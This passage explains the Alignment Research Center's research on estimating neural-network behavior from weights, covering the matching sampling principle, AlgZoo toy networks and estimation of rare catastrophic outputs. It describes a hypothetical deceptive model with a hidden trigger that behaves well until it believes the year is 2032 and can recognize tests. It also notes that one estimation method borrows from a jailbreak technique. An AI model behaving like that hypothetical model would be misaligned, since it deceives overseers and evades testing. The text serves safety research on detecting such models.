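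ARC therefore rejected accuracy as a way to formalize the principle, because it ruled out a reasonable estimator and favored an unreasonable one. ARC still considers the principle correct but has not found a satisfactory way to formalize it.

Even a satisfactory version might not prevent cherry-picking. In the example with 1,000 numbers, the estimator treats each unseen number as equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it can never predict which way its estimate will move. The person choosing the arguments can predict this easily, but the estimator has no information about that person.

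### Whether the estimator must check its advice

The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check that its advice is true. The Alignment Research Center's reasons are that accuracy on average over training is already a guarantee, and that some true advice has no short verification. The guarantee would come from pairing each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that writes the advice in time at most proportional to the training time.

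An extreme case shows why some true advice is hard to verify. A network might have 1,000 bits of weights and 10,000 possible inputs, with each setting of the weights producing an unrelated, random pattern of 0s and 1s as outputs. Most settings give an average output close to 0.5, but if someone searched all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings for the one with the highest average, that average would be about 0.68. Only the search explains why it is so high. If advice stated that the weights came from such a search, an estimator that accepted this could work out 0.68 without running the network. An estimator that required verification would have to check a large share of the 10,000 inputs, while 100 random samples would get within about 0.05.

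An estimator without trusted advice gets extra time by a factor equal to the size of the weights, which is 1,000 here and would be in the trillions for the largest language models. This is enough because either the estimator has time to check every input, or there are so many inputs that even the luckiest setting of the weights averages close to 0.5.

ARC has also considered an approach in which the estimator does check its advice. The advice would be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the network, and the estimator would run it to confirm that the result matches. The approach assumes that any structure that could mislead an estimator also makes the network compressible. Once the advice has removed all such structure, a method that works for random networks might work for what remains. ARC does not know whether an algorithm could find the compressed version during training. How the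 approach would handle the lucky network is also unclear, because its short description ("the setting with the highest average") takes an enormous search to turn back into the network.

Unchecked advice fits poorly with one of ARC's original aims, machine verification. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues classified methods by whether humans can understand them or machines can verify them, and listed formal heuristic arguments, like formal proofs, as machine verifiable. A machine can compute an estimate from unchecked advice without confirming that the advice is true, so anyone relying on the estimate has to trust the explaining algorithm and the training record it used. A developer would have both, but a regulator with only the weights and the advice might have to repeat the whole training run, with the same random choices, to confirm that the advice was genuine.

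The regulator could use a check that takes less computation, choosing random contexts after the developer submits the advice and comparing the estimates with sampling results. This would expose advice that was wrong about common behavior, but it would miss a false claim that affected only one output in a billion.

Preventing cherry-picking requires controlling how arguments are selected, not just having the estimator verify its advice. In the example with 1,000 numbers, every argument is true and easy to check, but the estimate is wrong because of which ones someone chose to present. ARC's current plan controls selection better than its 2022 framework. The explaining algorithm would build a single explanation of the whole network during training, instead of collecting arguments about one question, so nobody could pick only the arguments that favor a particular answer.

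That protection could weaken if developers then trained the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. Training would tend to keep any change that lowered the estimate, including changes that exploited an error in the estimator without lowering the true probability. The explaining algorithm would have to record this selection, and the estimator would have to correct for it, as with the lucky network. ARC does not yet have an explaining algorithm that can do this for a deep trained network.

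## Finding the structure in a trained network

An estimator for a random network can assume that the weights follow no pattern. Training changes the weights until the network does something in particular, so this assumption no longer holds. The estimator then needs an explanation that describes the pattern, and someone has to find that explanation.

### How training misleads the default estimate

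One example is a network with many inputs, one extremely wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and a single output. The first-layer weights are random. The output neuron uses the second-layer weights to take a weighted sum of the hidden activations, then applies a ReLU.

Each hidden activation, as a function of the inputs, contains a small multiple of x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product of the first four inputs. The multiple is positive for about half of the neurons and negative for the others. If the second-layer weights are random too, these terms and many similar ones mostly cancel in the second layer's weighted sum, which is close to Gaussian.

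Now suppose we train only the second layer, with x₁x₂x₃x₄ as the target for the sum. Training gives positive weights to the neurons with positive multiples of x₁x₂x₃x₄ and negative weights to the others. These multiples now add up, while everything else still cancels. For standard Gaussian inputs, the average output after the final ReLU is about 0.203. An estimator that had the exact mean and variance of the sum but treated it as Gaussian would give 0.399, almost twice as much.

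Covariance propagation would have trouble estimating even the variance. For each pair of hidden neurons, it keeps only the first term of the covariance series, because in a random network the later terms are tiny and have unrelated signs. After training, the later terms are still tiny, but the second-layer weights align their signs, so they add up over all the pairs, whose number is the square of the number of neurons. No single weight looks unusual, because the pattern is in how the second layer relates to the first.

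Advice that the sum is close to x₁x₂x₃x₄ would correct the estimate. A person can write that advice in this case only because a person chose the target.

### Searching for an explanation

One way to automate the search, which ARC has proposed, is to fit a general-purpose explanation by gradient descent to reduce its total surprise. The explanation's adjustable numbers might describe a simplified distribution for each layer's activations.

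ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. It argues for optimism on the grounds that, with a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations would become a search with an objective that a computer can calculate.

A search like this needs a score that directs it to the right facts. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can write one. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory of gravity that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. If the score rewarded such explanations, the search could use its whole computing budget rediscovering Newton's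 theory, which the model never learned, before finding anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi calls this the problem of capacity allocation, and wrote that ARC had no solution.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan no longer requires such choices. The search would learn one explanation of the whole network instead of explanations of particular behaviors, and use it to answer typical questions. For a network with a trillion weights, the explanation would contain roughly a trillion numbers. It would leave out unimportant, unstructured details, which the estimator would work out by using more computation on a question. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question itself. The researcher conceded that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The reply answers Matolcsi only if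 one explanation of that size is enough and an algorithm can find it.

The other procedure is to build the explanation during training. Finding an explanation from scratch for a finished network might take an enormous search, but each training step changes the network only slightly. Suppose each step tried random changes to the weights until one lowered the loss, which took about a thousand tries. If the explanation was good before the step, and its update takes no more bits to specify than the weight change, about a thousand tries should find that update too. ARC finds it plausible that a similar argument covers gradient descent, which is harder to analyze.

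An explanation can be longer than what it explains, so the argument cannot rely on explanations always being smaller. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but distant cells might be correlated because a particular pattern of 250 cells travels across the grid, and that pattern takes more bits to describe than the rule. However, the pattern can produce a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance in a large enough grid. A search of random grids that uses as much computation as the simulation would therefore find the pattern about as quickly as it appears. ARC conjectures that the work of finding an explanation is limited by the work of finding and running the model, whatever the explanation's length.

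### Train and explain

The matching sampling principle, in its basic form, is only the claim that good advice exists. A second version from the Alignment Research Center, called "train and explain", adds the claim that an algorithm can find the advice in a reasonable time.

Let *s* stand for all the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step. The training algorithm *T* turns *s* into weights, *T*(*s*). The explaining algorithm *E* receives the same random choices and produces the advice, *E*(*s*). The principle says that each type of network has one estimator *G*, and that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, such that

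Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

The first line limits the explaining time to a constant multiple of the training time. The second is the earlier condition on the error, now averaged over training runs as well as contexts. The estimator must still be mechanistic and take no longer than the sampling it is compared with. Developers who changed their training method might need a new explaining algorithm but could keep the same estimator.

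The time limit makes the principle useful but harder to satisfy. If explaining took exactly as long as training, a developer would pay twice as much for computation, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. With no limit on either algorithm, the statement reduces to the basic principle. A random network is the opposite extreme, because its "training" only draws random numbers, so the explaining algorithm has no time to do anything interesting.

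Because the explaining algorithm receives *s*, it can replay the training run and record new structure as it forms. This also guards against structure that someone has deliberately hidden in the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not settled how to write down that record. In ARC's 2026 overview, one of its researchers considers AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce the network, though very slowly. Longer programs could reproduce it faster. The advice might be a series of such programs, each longer and faster than the last, which would explain the strange weights as an ordinary result of a known process.

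He says these thoughts are half-baked because ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

### Networks with a trained second layer

The Alignment Research Center's most detailed attempt at a trained network uses the same design as the x₁x₂x₃x₄ example, with random first-layer weights and a trained second layer. ARC divides the work into two problems. The first is to find an estimator that, given suitable advice, matches sampling for any second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer. The second is to find an algorithm that produces this advice from the record of training, in time proportional to the length of the record.

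ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. ARC instead skips the individual hidden neurons and describes the sum that reaches the output neuron as a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's Hermite coefficients of degree *d* form a table with *d* indices, each running over all the inputs. ARC named these tables after the Hebrew letter shin. In the example, the only sizable entries are in the degree-4 table, at the positions that combine inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4.

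The advice consists of these tables. A network with 30 inputs has 810,000 entries in its degree-4 table, so the table fits within the length limit if the second layer has about a million weights. In general, ARC finds that every table it needs will fit as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is measured against. ARC also believes that an algorithm can learn the tables while the network trains. Each entry is a sum over the hidden neurons, weighted by the second-layer weights, so changing those weights has a simple effect on the tables.

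The unsolved step is computing an estimate from the tables. The estimator uses the cumulants of the sum, and each cumulant is an infinite series. To compute one term of the series, the estimator takes several copies of the tables, pairs up their indices, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results.

In the example, the fourth cumulant uses four copies of the degree-4 table. Each of the four inputs appears once in every copy, and there are three ways to pair up four copies, so there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Three of them split the copies into two unconnected pairs and do not count, which leaves a fourth cumulant of 78, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. The sixth cumulant involves 49,440 combinations. A network trained on a more complicated target would have many sizable entries in tables of several degrees, and a single combination could include copies of different tables.

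If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. If the layer is only large, ARC needs a faster way to compute the terms and a way to identify negligible terms without computing them. ARC reported substantial partial progress on this in 2025 but has not published a solution.

Even a full solution would cover only a narrow case, leaving out deeper networks, hidden layers about as wide as the input, and training of the first layer. ARC also warns that a complicated algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice, although it could be faster on typical networks than its worst-case guarantee. A simpler problem also remains open. ARC can estimate how often a point falls inside a set of random half-spaces, but it does not know how to do this when a learning algorithm has chosen the half-spaces, or whether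 doing so would require advice.

### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC has also worked in the other direction, starting from tiny networks with every weight trained. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks. Large language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC thinks that fully understanding the large models practically requires understanding the small ones.

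ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that receive a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. After each number xₜ, the network updates its list of hidden activations hₜ, which starts at zero, by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

and at the end it multiplies the activations by a third set of weights to get a score for each position. Here *A* and *b* are weights, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The table gives the results for three such networks, from the Alignment Research Center's analysis.

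| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights | Full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | No |

### Ten weights and forty bits

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC found a set of weights that solves this case perfectly. One neuron ends up holding ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the scores compare the two. If the sequence is 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

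The trained network is a slightly inaccurate version of this. Its calculation is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The points where a ReLU switches divide the plane of possible inputs into six sectors that meet at the origin. Within each sector, the difference between the two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. The network is right whenever this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

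In four of the sectors, the coefficient that favors the correct answer is larger. In the other two, which run along the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore tilted from the correct line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two sectors. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the sum of the two tilts divided by 2π. This is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

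To score the explanation by surprise accounting, ARC counted the facts about the weights that it had to check:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in *A* is larger or smaller than 1 in size, take 14 bits.
- The larger coefficient in each of four sectors takes 4 bits.
- The near-equality in the other two sectors takes 11 bits each, because a match to 1 part in 2,048 is that unlikely by chance.

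The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such high accuracy. ARC can therefore claim a full understanding by its own standard.

### Why checking every region stops working

This analysis amounts to checking every region of the input space in which the network is linear. The ten-weight network has two neurons and two steps, so it has four on-or-off switches and at most 16 combinations, of which six occur. The 32-weight network has 12 switches and at most 4,096 combinations. The 432-weight network has 160 switches and at most about 10⁴⁸ combinations. Most of these would never occur, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

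The explanation then does badly on both of ARC's measures. The 432 weights take up about 13,800 bits at 32 bits each, and training cannot have supplied more optimization than that. If checking each region adds even one bit of surprise, an explanation with more than 13,800 regions has more surprise than full understanding allows. Checking regions also uses computation that could go to sampling, and 10,000 random sequences are enough to measure this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

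ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-weight network. If two regions are nearly mirror images, one check can cover both. ARC produced two estimates, which use different symmetries and amounts of computation. To compare them with sampling, it added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the noisy copies, because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but the analysis led it to a hand-built network with 99.99 percent accuracy, compared with 98.5 percent for the trained one.

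### Knowing the neurons without getting an estimate

The 432-weight network has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with recognizable functions. It found five, numbered 2, 4, 6, 7 and 1, which receive almost no input from the other eleven.

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or 0 if they were all negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they go through these values:

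| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the latest number minus that sum, or 0 if the result is negative. Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 1 at the end of this sequence.

Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar values, but neuron 6 ignores the second most recent number and neuron 1 ignores the third most recent. A maximum that leaves out one position is useful for this task. It differs from the overall maximum only when the omitted number is the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten of these maximums and reaches 99 percent accuracy.

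None of this gave ARC a usable estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections to one another. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network, so the hand-built network's 99 percent accuracy is not an estimate of the trained network's 95.3 percent. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not calculate how the errors affect the answer. A small error in a neuron can change the answer when the scores for two positions are close, and the network's accuracy depends on those inputs. Without any analysis, an estimator would guess chance accuracy, 10 percent.

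Gabriel Wu's account of his max-of-k transformer followed the calculation from the input to the answer, so he could carry distributions through every step. In the recurrent network, ARC can follow only a part of the calculation that stops before the output. ARC expects that a competitive estimate would have to combine the analysis of neurons with region-by-region checking that exploits symmetries, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this analysis and checking.

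### The open challenge

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as sampling does. It suggested testing a method on noisy copies of the network or, preferably, on networks trained from different random starting points, which takes more compute. It also supplied five more networks of the same design. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

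At least two people tried to find the network's structure and described their progress in comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. One found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and the time since the largest appeared. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce this behavior, and had not examined large parts of the network.

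The other commenter set every number in the sequence to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 percent. With these simplified inputs, the activations follow a spiral over time, and the position on the spiral encodes the answer. An adjustment about a quarter of the size encodes whether the largest or second-largest number comes first.

A reply asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, and noted that the correlations would have to be derived from the weights, not observed. The commenter then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step for every pair of positions, which makes the network's calculation linear, and analyzed the result, but did not estimate the accuracy. Setting the other eight numbers to zero also leaves out the errors, which an estimate most needs to explain. If the network is always right when those numbers are zero, its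 4.7 percent of errors must come from their effect, and an estimate that ignored them would be close to 100 percent.

Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. ARC has announced no solution on its blog, and the White-Box Estimation Challenge that followed in May uses only random networks. In August, Christiano announced his return in *Returning to ARC* and wrote that his main focus for the next six months would be developing ways to find mechanistic explanations and using them against misalignment.

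## Estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic

An estimate of a 432-weight network's accuracy is easy to check, because ten thousand samples are enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually wants to estimate how often a capable AI system would do something catastrophic, which no practical number of samples could check. Its researchers call the general problem low probability estimation.

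### The model, the detector and the inputs

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the task with an imaginary engineering assistant, *M*, that receives a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). Its developers worry that it might one day suggest something that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never happen. Destroying all life on Earth counts, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though clearly bad, does not.

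A catastrophe detector, *C*, marks each action 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. If *D* is the distribution of inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is

E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))]

Nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that people already trust. It would have more time to think than the assistant, and it could question the assistant about each part of a plan, look for inconsistencies, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. All this could make the detector much slower than the assistant, and too slow to run on every output after release. Developers would instead use it during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and reduce it.

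### Why tiny probabilities matter

A model's probability of catastrophe can go from very small to large when its inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that, unknown to its developers, checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as they want until then, when it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model would probably notice other details that don't fit. The probability of catastrophe might be one in a trillion during testing and nearly 100% in 2032.

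The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch such a model through its mistakes. Even a model that is extremely good at recognizing tests should occasionally mistake one for the real world and act on its plan. A benign model could only produce a catastrophe by accident, which should be rare because catastrophic plans are so complicated. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher rate of catastrophic behavior, even if neither model fails in a billion tests. Even a quite inaccurate estimate of that rate could be enough to distinguish them.

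Sampling cannot provide even a rough estimate when the event is very rare. If the true probability is *p*, averaging *N* random outputs gives a typical error of about 1/√(*Np*) times *p*. With a million samples and a one-in-a-billion event, that is about 32 times *p*. Always guessing 0 gives an error of only *p*, so sampling does worse than that guess once *p* falls below 1/*N*.

Developers usually deal with rare failures through adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that cause bad behavior, and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. This works only if the team finds such an input. ARC suggests treating the team's search method as the distribution *D* instead. Even if the team has never succeeded, its method has some probability of finding such an input, which developers could estimate and reduce.

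### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center has a simple example of how knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose someone examines the detector and finds that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Suppose they also learn from the structure of the model and the input distribution that the three conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

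10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by sampling whole outputs would take about 10¹⁸ samples, enough to expect one catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total.

Both figures are minimums. A million samples have a 37 percent chance of missing a one-in-a-million event entirely, and if the samples miss any of the three conditions, the whole estimate is 0. Estimating each probability to within about 10 percent takes 100 million samples per condition. That is 300 million in total, still about three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

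This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single plan inside the model made them all hold together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A deceptive model would have this kind of structure. ARC therefore needs to derive the independence from the weights, because no feasible sample could show whether three such rare conditions tend to occur together.

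### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a particular token, such as "tree," and asked how often the model would give it the highest logit in the vocabulary. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words. Each distribution draws each token independently, so the inputs look like jumbled text of a certain kind.

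To find the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through the models and counted how often each token was ranked most likely. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The measurements are less certain at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. With that budget, ordinary sampling would miss even the most common of these tokens about half the time.

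Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when the first three tokens are all "oak," and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being "oak." The true probability is one in a million. If the altered distribution raises each chance to 1 in 2, an eighth of the samples will produce "tree." These inputs were 125,000 times less likely under the original distribution, so each counts as 1/125,000 of a sample. An eighth of 1/125,000 is one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it.

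Choosing the altered distribution is difficult. If three "elm" tokens also produced "tree," the altered distribution in this example would almost never draw them, and the estimate would be half the true value. The samples would not reveal the mistake. The altered distribution therefore has to make the rare output common without concentrating on one way of producing it.

Wu and Hilton's simpler version samples each token independently. It uses gradients to measure how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more likely. The other version, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, takes a random walk through possible inputs. It changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favors inputs with a high target logit, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination. It proposes changes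 using a technique adapted from greedy coordinate gradient, a method of writing prompts that get past a model's safety training.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs and extends the pattern in its activations to inputs that weren't run. In the simpler one, Wu and Hilton recorded how far the target's logit fell below the highest logit on each input and fitted a Gaussian to these gaps. If the gap averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it would have to fall five standard deviations below its average for the target to have the highest logit, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

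A Gaussian that fits the typical cases can be badly wrong about the extremes, and Hilton says this happened here. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids the problem by reusing the actual values. It splits the model's last-layer activations for each input into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, which are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes that the two are independent, so that any part along the direction could have occurred with any remainder.

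Suppose the target wins whenever the part and the remainder add up to more than 10. One input gives 9 and 0, and another gives 2 and 3. Neither sum exceeds 10, but the 9 from the first input and the 3 from the second add up to 12. One of the four combinations wins, so the estimate is 1/4. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The method sorts the parts so that it can count the winning combinations without checking each one, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

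Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7. The larger penalty for low estimates suits safety work, where underestimating a risk is usually the worse error. The table ranks the methods.

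| Method | Searches for inputs that trigger the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | Yes | Among the best, and stronger on the smaller models |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | Yes | Among the best, and stronger on the larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | No | In between |
| Gaussian fitted to the gap | No | Barely better than one fixed guess for every token |

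All the methods did much better on some input distributions than on others.

### Why the input search won, and why ARC still looks inside

The conditions favored methods that search for inputs. The models were small, the inputs had no grammar to preserve, and the behavior was a single output token, so gradients could lead almost directly to the inputs that produced it. Quadratic logit decomposition made little use of the model's structure, since it used only the last layer and made a single presumption of independence. Hilton says that the methods ARC hopes for would use the intermediate layers much more.

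ARC prefers estimates that don't depend on finding inputs because in some cases no search could succeed. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input whose hash starts with 100 zero bits, so importance sampling fails. But treating the hash as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Similarly, the model waiting for 2032 would behave badly only on an input that convinced it the year had come, and testers may be unable to write one.

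With a method that estimates probabilities from a network's structure, testers would only need a distribution that gives a convincing input some small chance. Hilton suggests leaving blanks for details such as the president's name in a fake news article from 2032, and filling them in at random. Almost every version would still look wrong to the model. But an algorithm might detect that one neuron checks the name, that others check other details, and that the model would misbehave if every check passed, without having to find a version that passes them all.

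This argument concerns hard cases, and ARC has not shown that its methods can handle them in a trained language model. In the only direct test, the methods that search for inputs did better. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that their setting is far from the real problem. A simple filter could block a single dangerous token, and real catastrophes would involve long outputs or many steps of interaction with the outside world.

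### Extrapolating from ordinary tests

Other researchers estimate rare behavior without a theory of the model's internals. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured the probability that a model would respond to each of many test queries with some harmful behavior. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they tested more queries, so they extended the trend to the number of queries the model would receive after release. Their forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

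This forecasting method works on full-sized models today, while none of ARC's methods do. But it assumes that the queries after release will resemble those in the test and that there will just be more of them. A model that behaves catastrophically only from 2032 onward would show no sign of trouble on earlier queries, so the forecast would miss the danger.

A rare failure can also come from the model's random choices rather than from an unusual query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that safety tests focus on which queries produce harmful answers and neglect how often a given query does. A model that answers a query safely a thousand times may still answer it harmfully once in a million, and it may receive billions of queries a day. The paper proposes an efficient way to measure this risk.

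### The tails of random networks

Methods that work from the weights have done better on rare outputs in random MLPs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3, and cumulant propagation can estimate it by treating the threshold as one more activation function.

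The third cumulant matters much more here than it does for an ordinary average. For a standard Gaussian, the probability of exceeding 3 is 0.00135. If the distribution has the same mean and variance but a third cumulant of 0.1, the first correction from the Hermite series is

0.1 × c₃/6 = 0.1 × 0.0355/6 = 0.00059

which raises the estimate by 44 percent. The same lopsidedness has no effect at this order on the average of a ReLU, whose c₃ is 0 when the mean is 0.

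Wu and colleagues tested 205 random settings of the weights in networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, counting the threshold as the last. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs is less accurate than guessing 0 when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities of roughly 2 in a million, sampling would have a typical error of about 1,000 percent, while cumulant propagation had an error of less than 30 percent. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than sampling and three other baseline methods until the probabilities fell to about 2 in 100 million.

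These are the most encouraging results so far for estimating rare events from the weights, but they come from random networks, which have no hidden triggers. The output of a random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to push it in the same direction, and a few cumulants describe that well. Those cumulants could miss a trigger that a model learned in training.

### What a layer-by-layer estimate forgets

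Cumulant propagation describes a network's activations one layer at a time and discards the earlier layers as it goes. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed for estimating tail risk, partly because a network can compute the same thing twice. Suppose the first layer passes on its input *x* together with *h*(*x*), where *h* is a complicated function that looks random and outputs 0 or 1 about equally often. The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two values match, which they always do. But an estimator that cannot predict *h* treats the stored value as a coin flip unrelated to *x*, so it estimates a probability of 1/2. If the network compared 20 such values and output 1 only when all of them matched, the estimate would be about one in a million for an event that always happens.

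To avoid this, an estimator could model all the layers together, but it might then give some probability to combinations of activations that no input could produce. If the network checks its own activations for consistency, the estimator would predict that the check sometimes fails, although it never does.

If the estimator allows only combinations that real inputs produce, its estimate is exactly right for some distribution of inputs. A probability above 0 would then guarantee that a catastrophic input exists. Suppose a function has a 50 percent chance of being 0 everywhere and a 50 percent chance of being 1 on exactly one of its *N* inputs, and working out which case holds would take too much computation. The sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2*N*), but this estimator would generally have to output 0.

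ARC concludes that an estimator should track summary properties, such as averages of products, without requiring that any actual distribution has them. Cumulant propagation already does this within each layer. Researchers have yet to find a method that also keeps track of how each value arose.

A method that models a layer well overall may still miss the features that matter for catastrophe. ARC also considered describing activations as a sum of independent features, chosen to fit the whole distribution as closely as possible. A "lethality" feature might be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but almost irrelevant to typical inputs, so including it would do little to improve the average fit. Finding a better measure of fit is an open problem.

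### Training on the estimate

A developer with a good estimate of this probability could train the model to lower it. Ordinary training lowers the loss on sampled inputs, so it has no effect on an event that never appears in the sample, however large a loss the developers assign to that event. For example, an event with a probability of one in 10 billion per input has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a billion training inputs.

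Each step of cumulant propagation is a formula that involves the weights, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight would change the final estimate. Gradient descent can use this to lower the estimate directly. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training, and they tried it on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Both networks had four hidden layers. The teacher was 16 neurons wide and had random weights, and the student was 8 neurons wide. Training lowered a calculated estimate of the student's average difference from the teacher, without running any inputs through either network.

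The student learned well, but slightly more slowly than a student trained in the ordinary way with about the same number of operations per step. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The networks were also very narrow, which does not suit the method. To handle partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected for low loss, and a random part, but they leave the details to future work.

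The test shows that training without samples can work, but it did not involve a rare event, where the method should have its main advantage. Nobody has yet used the method to remove a rare failure from a network.

Wu and Hilton describe training a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophic behavior as a generalization of adversarial training. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, lowering it means training on the triggering inputs the search found, as a red team would. If the estimate comes from the model's internals, developers can lower it without seeing such an input. The estimate then has to be accurate for inputs nobody has found, with no examples to check it against.

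### Inputs known only through examples

A chatbot's inputs follow no simple formula, and developers know them only through examples. The Alignment Research Center suggests fitting a model to these examples, then propagating it through the network as if it were the input distribution.

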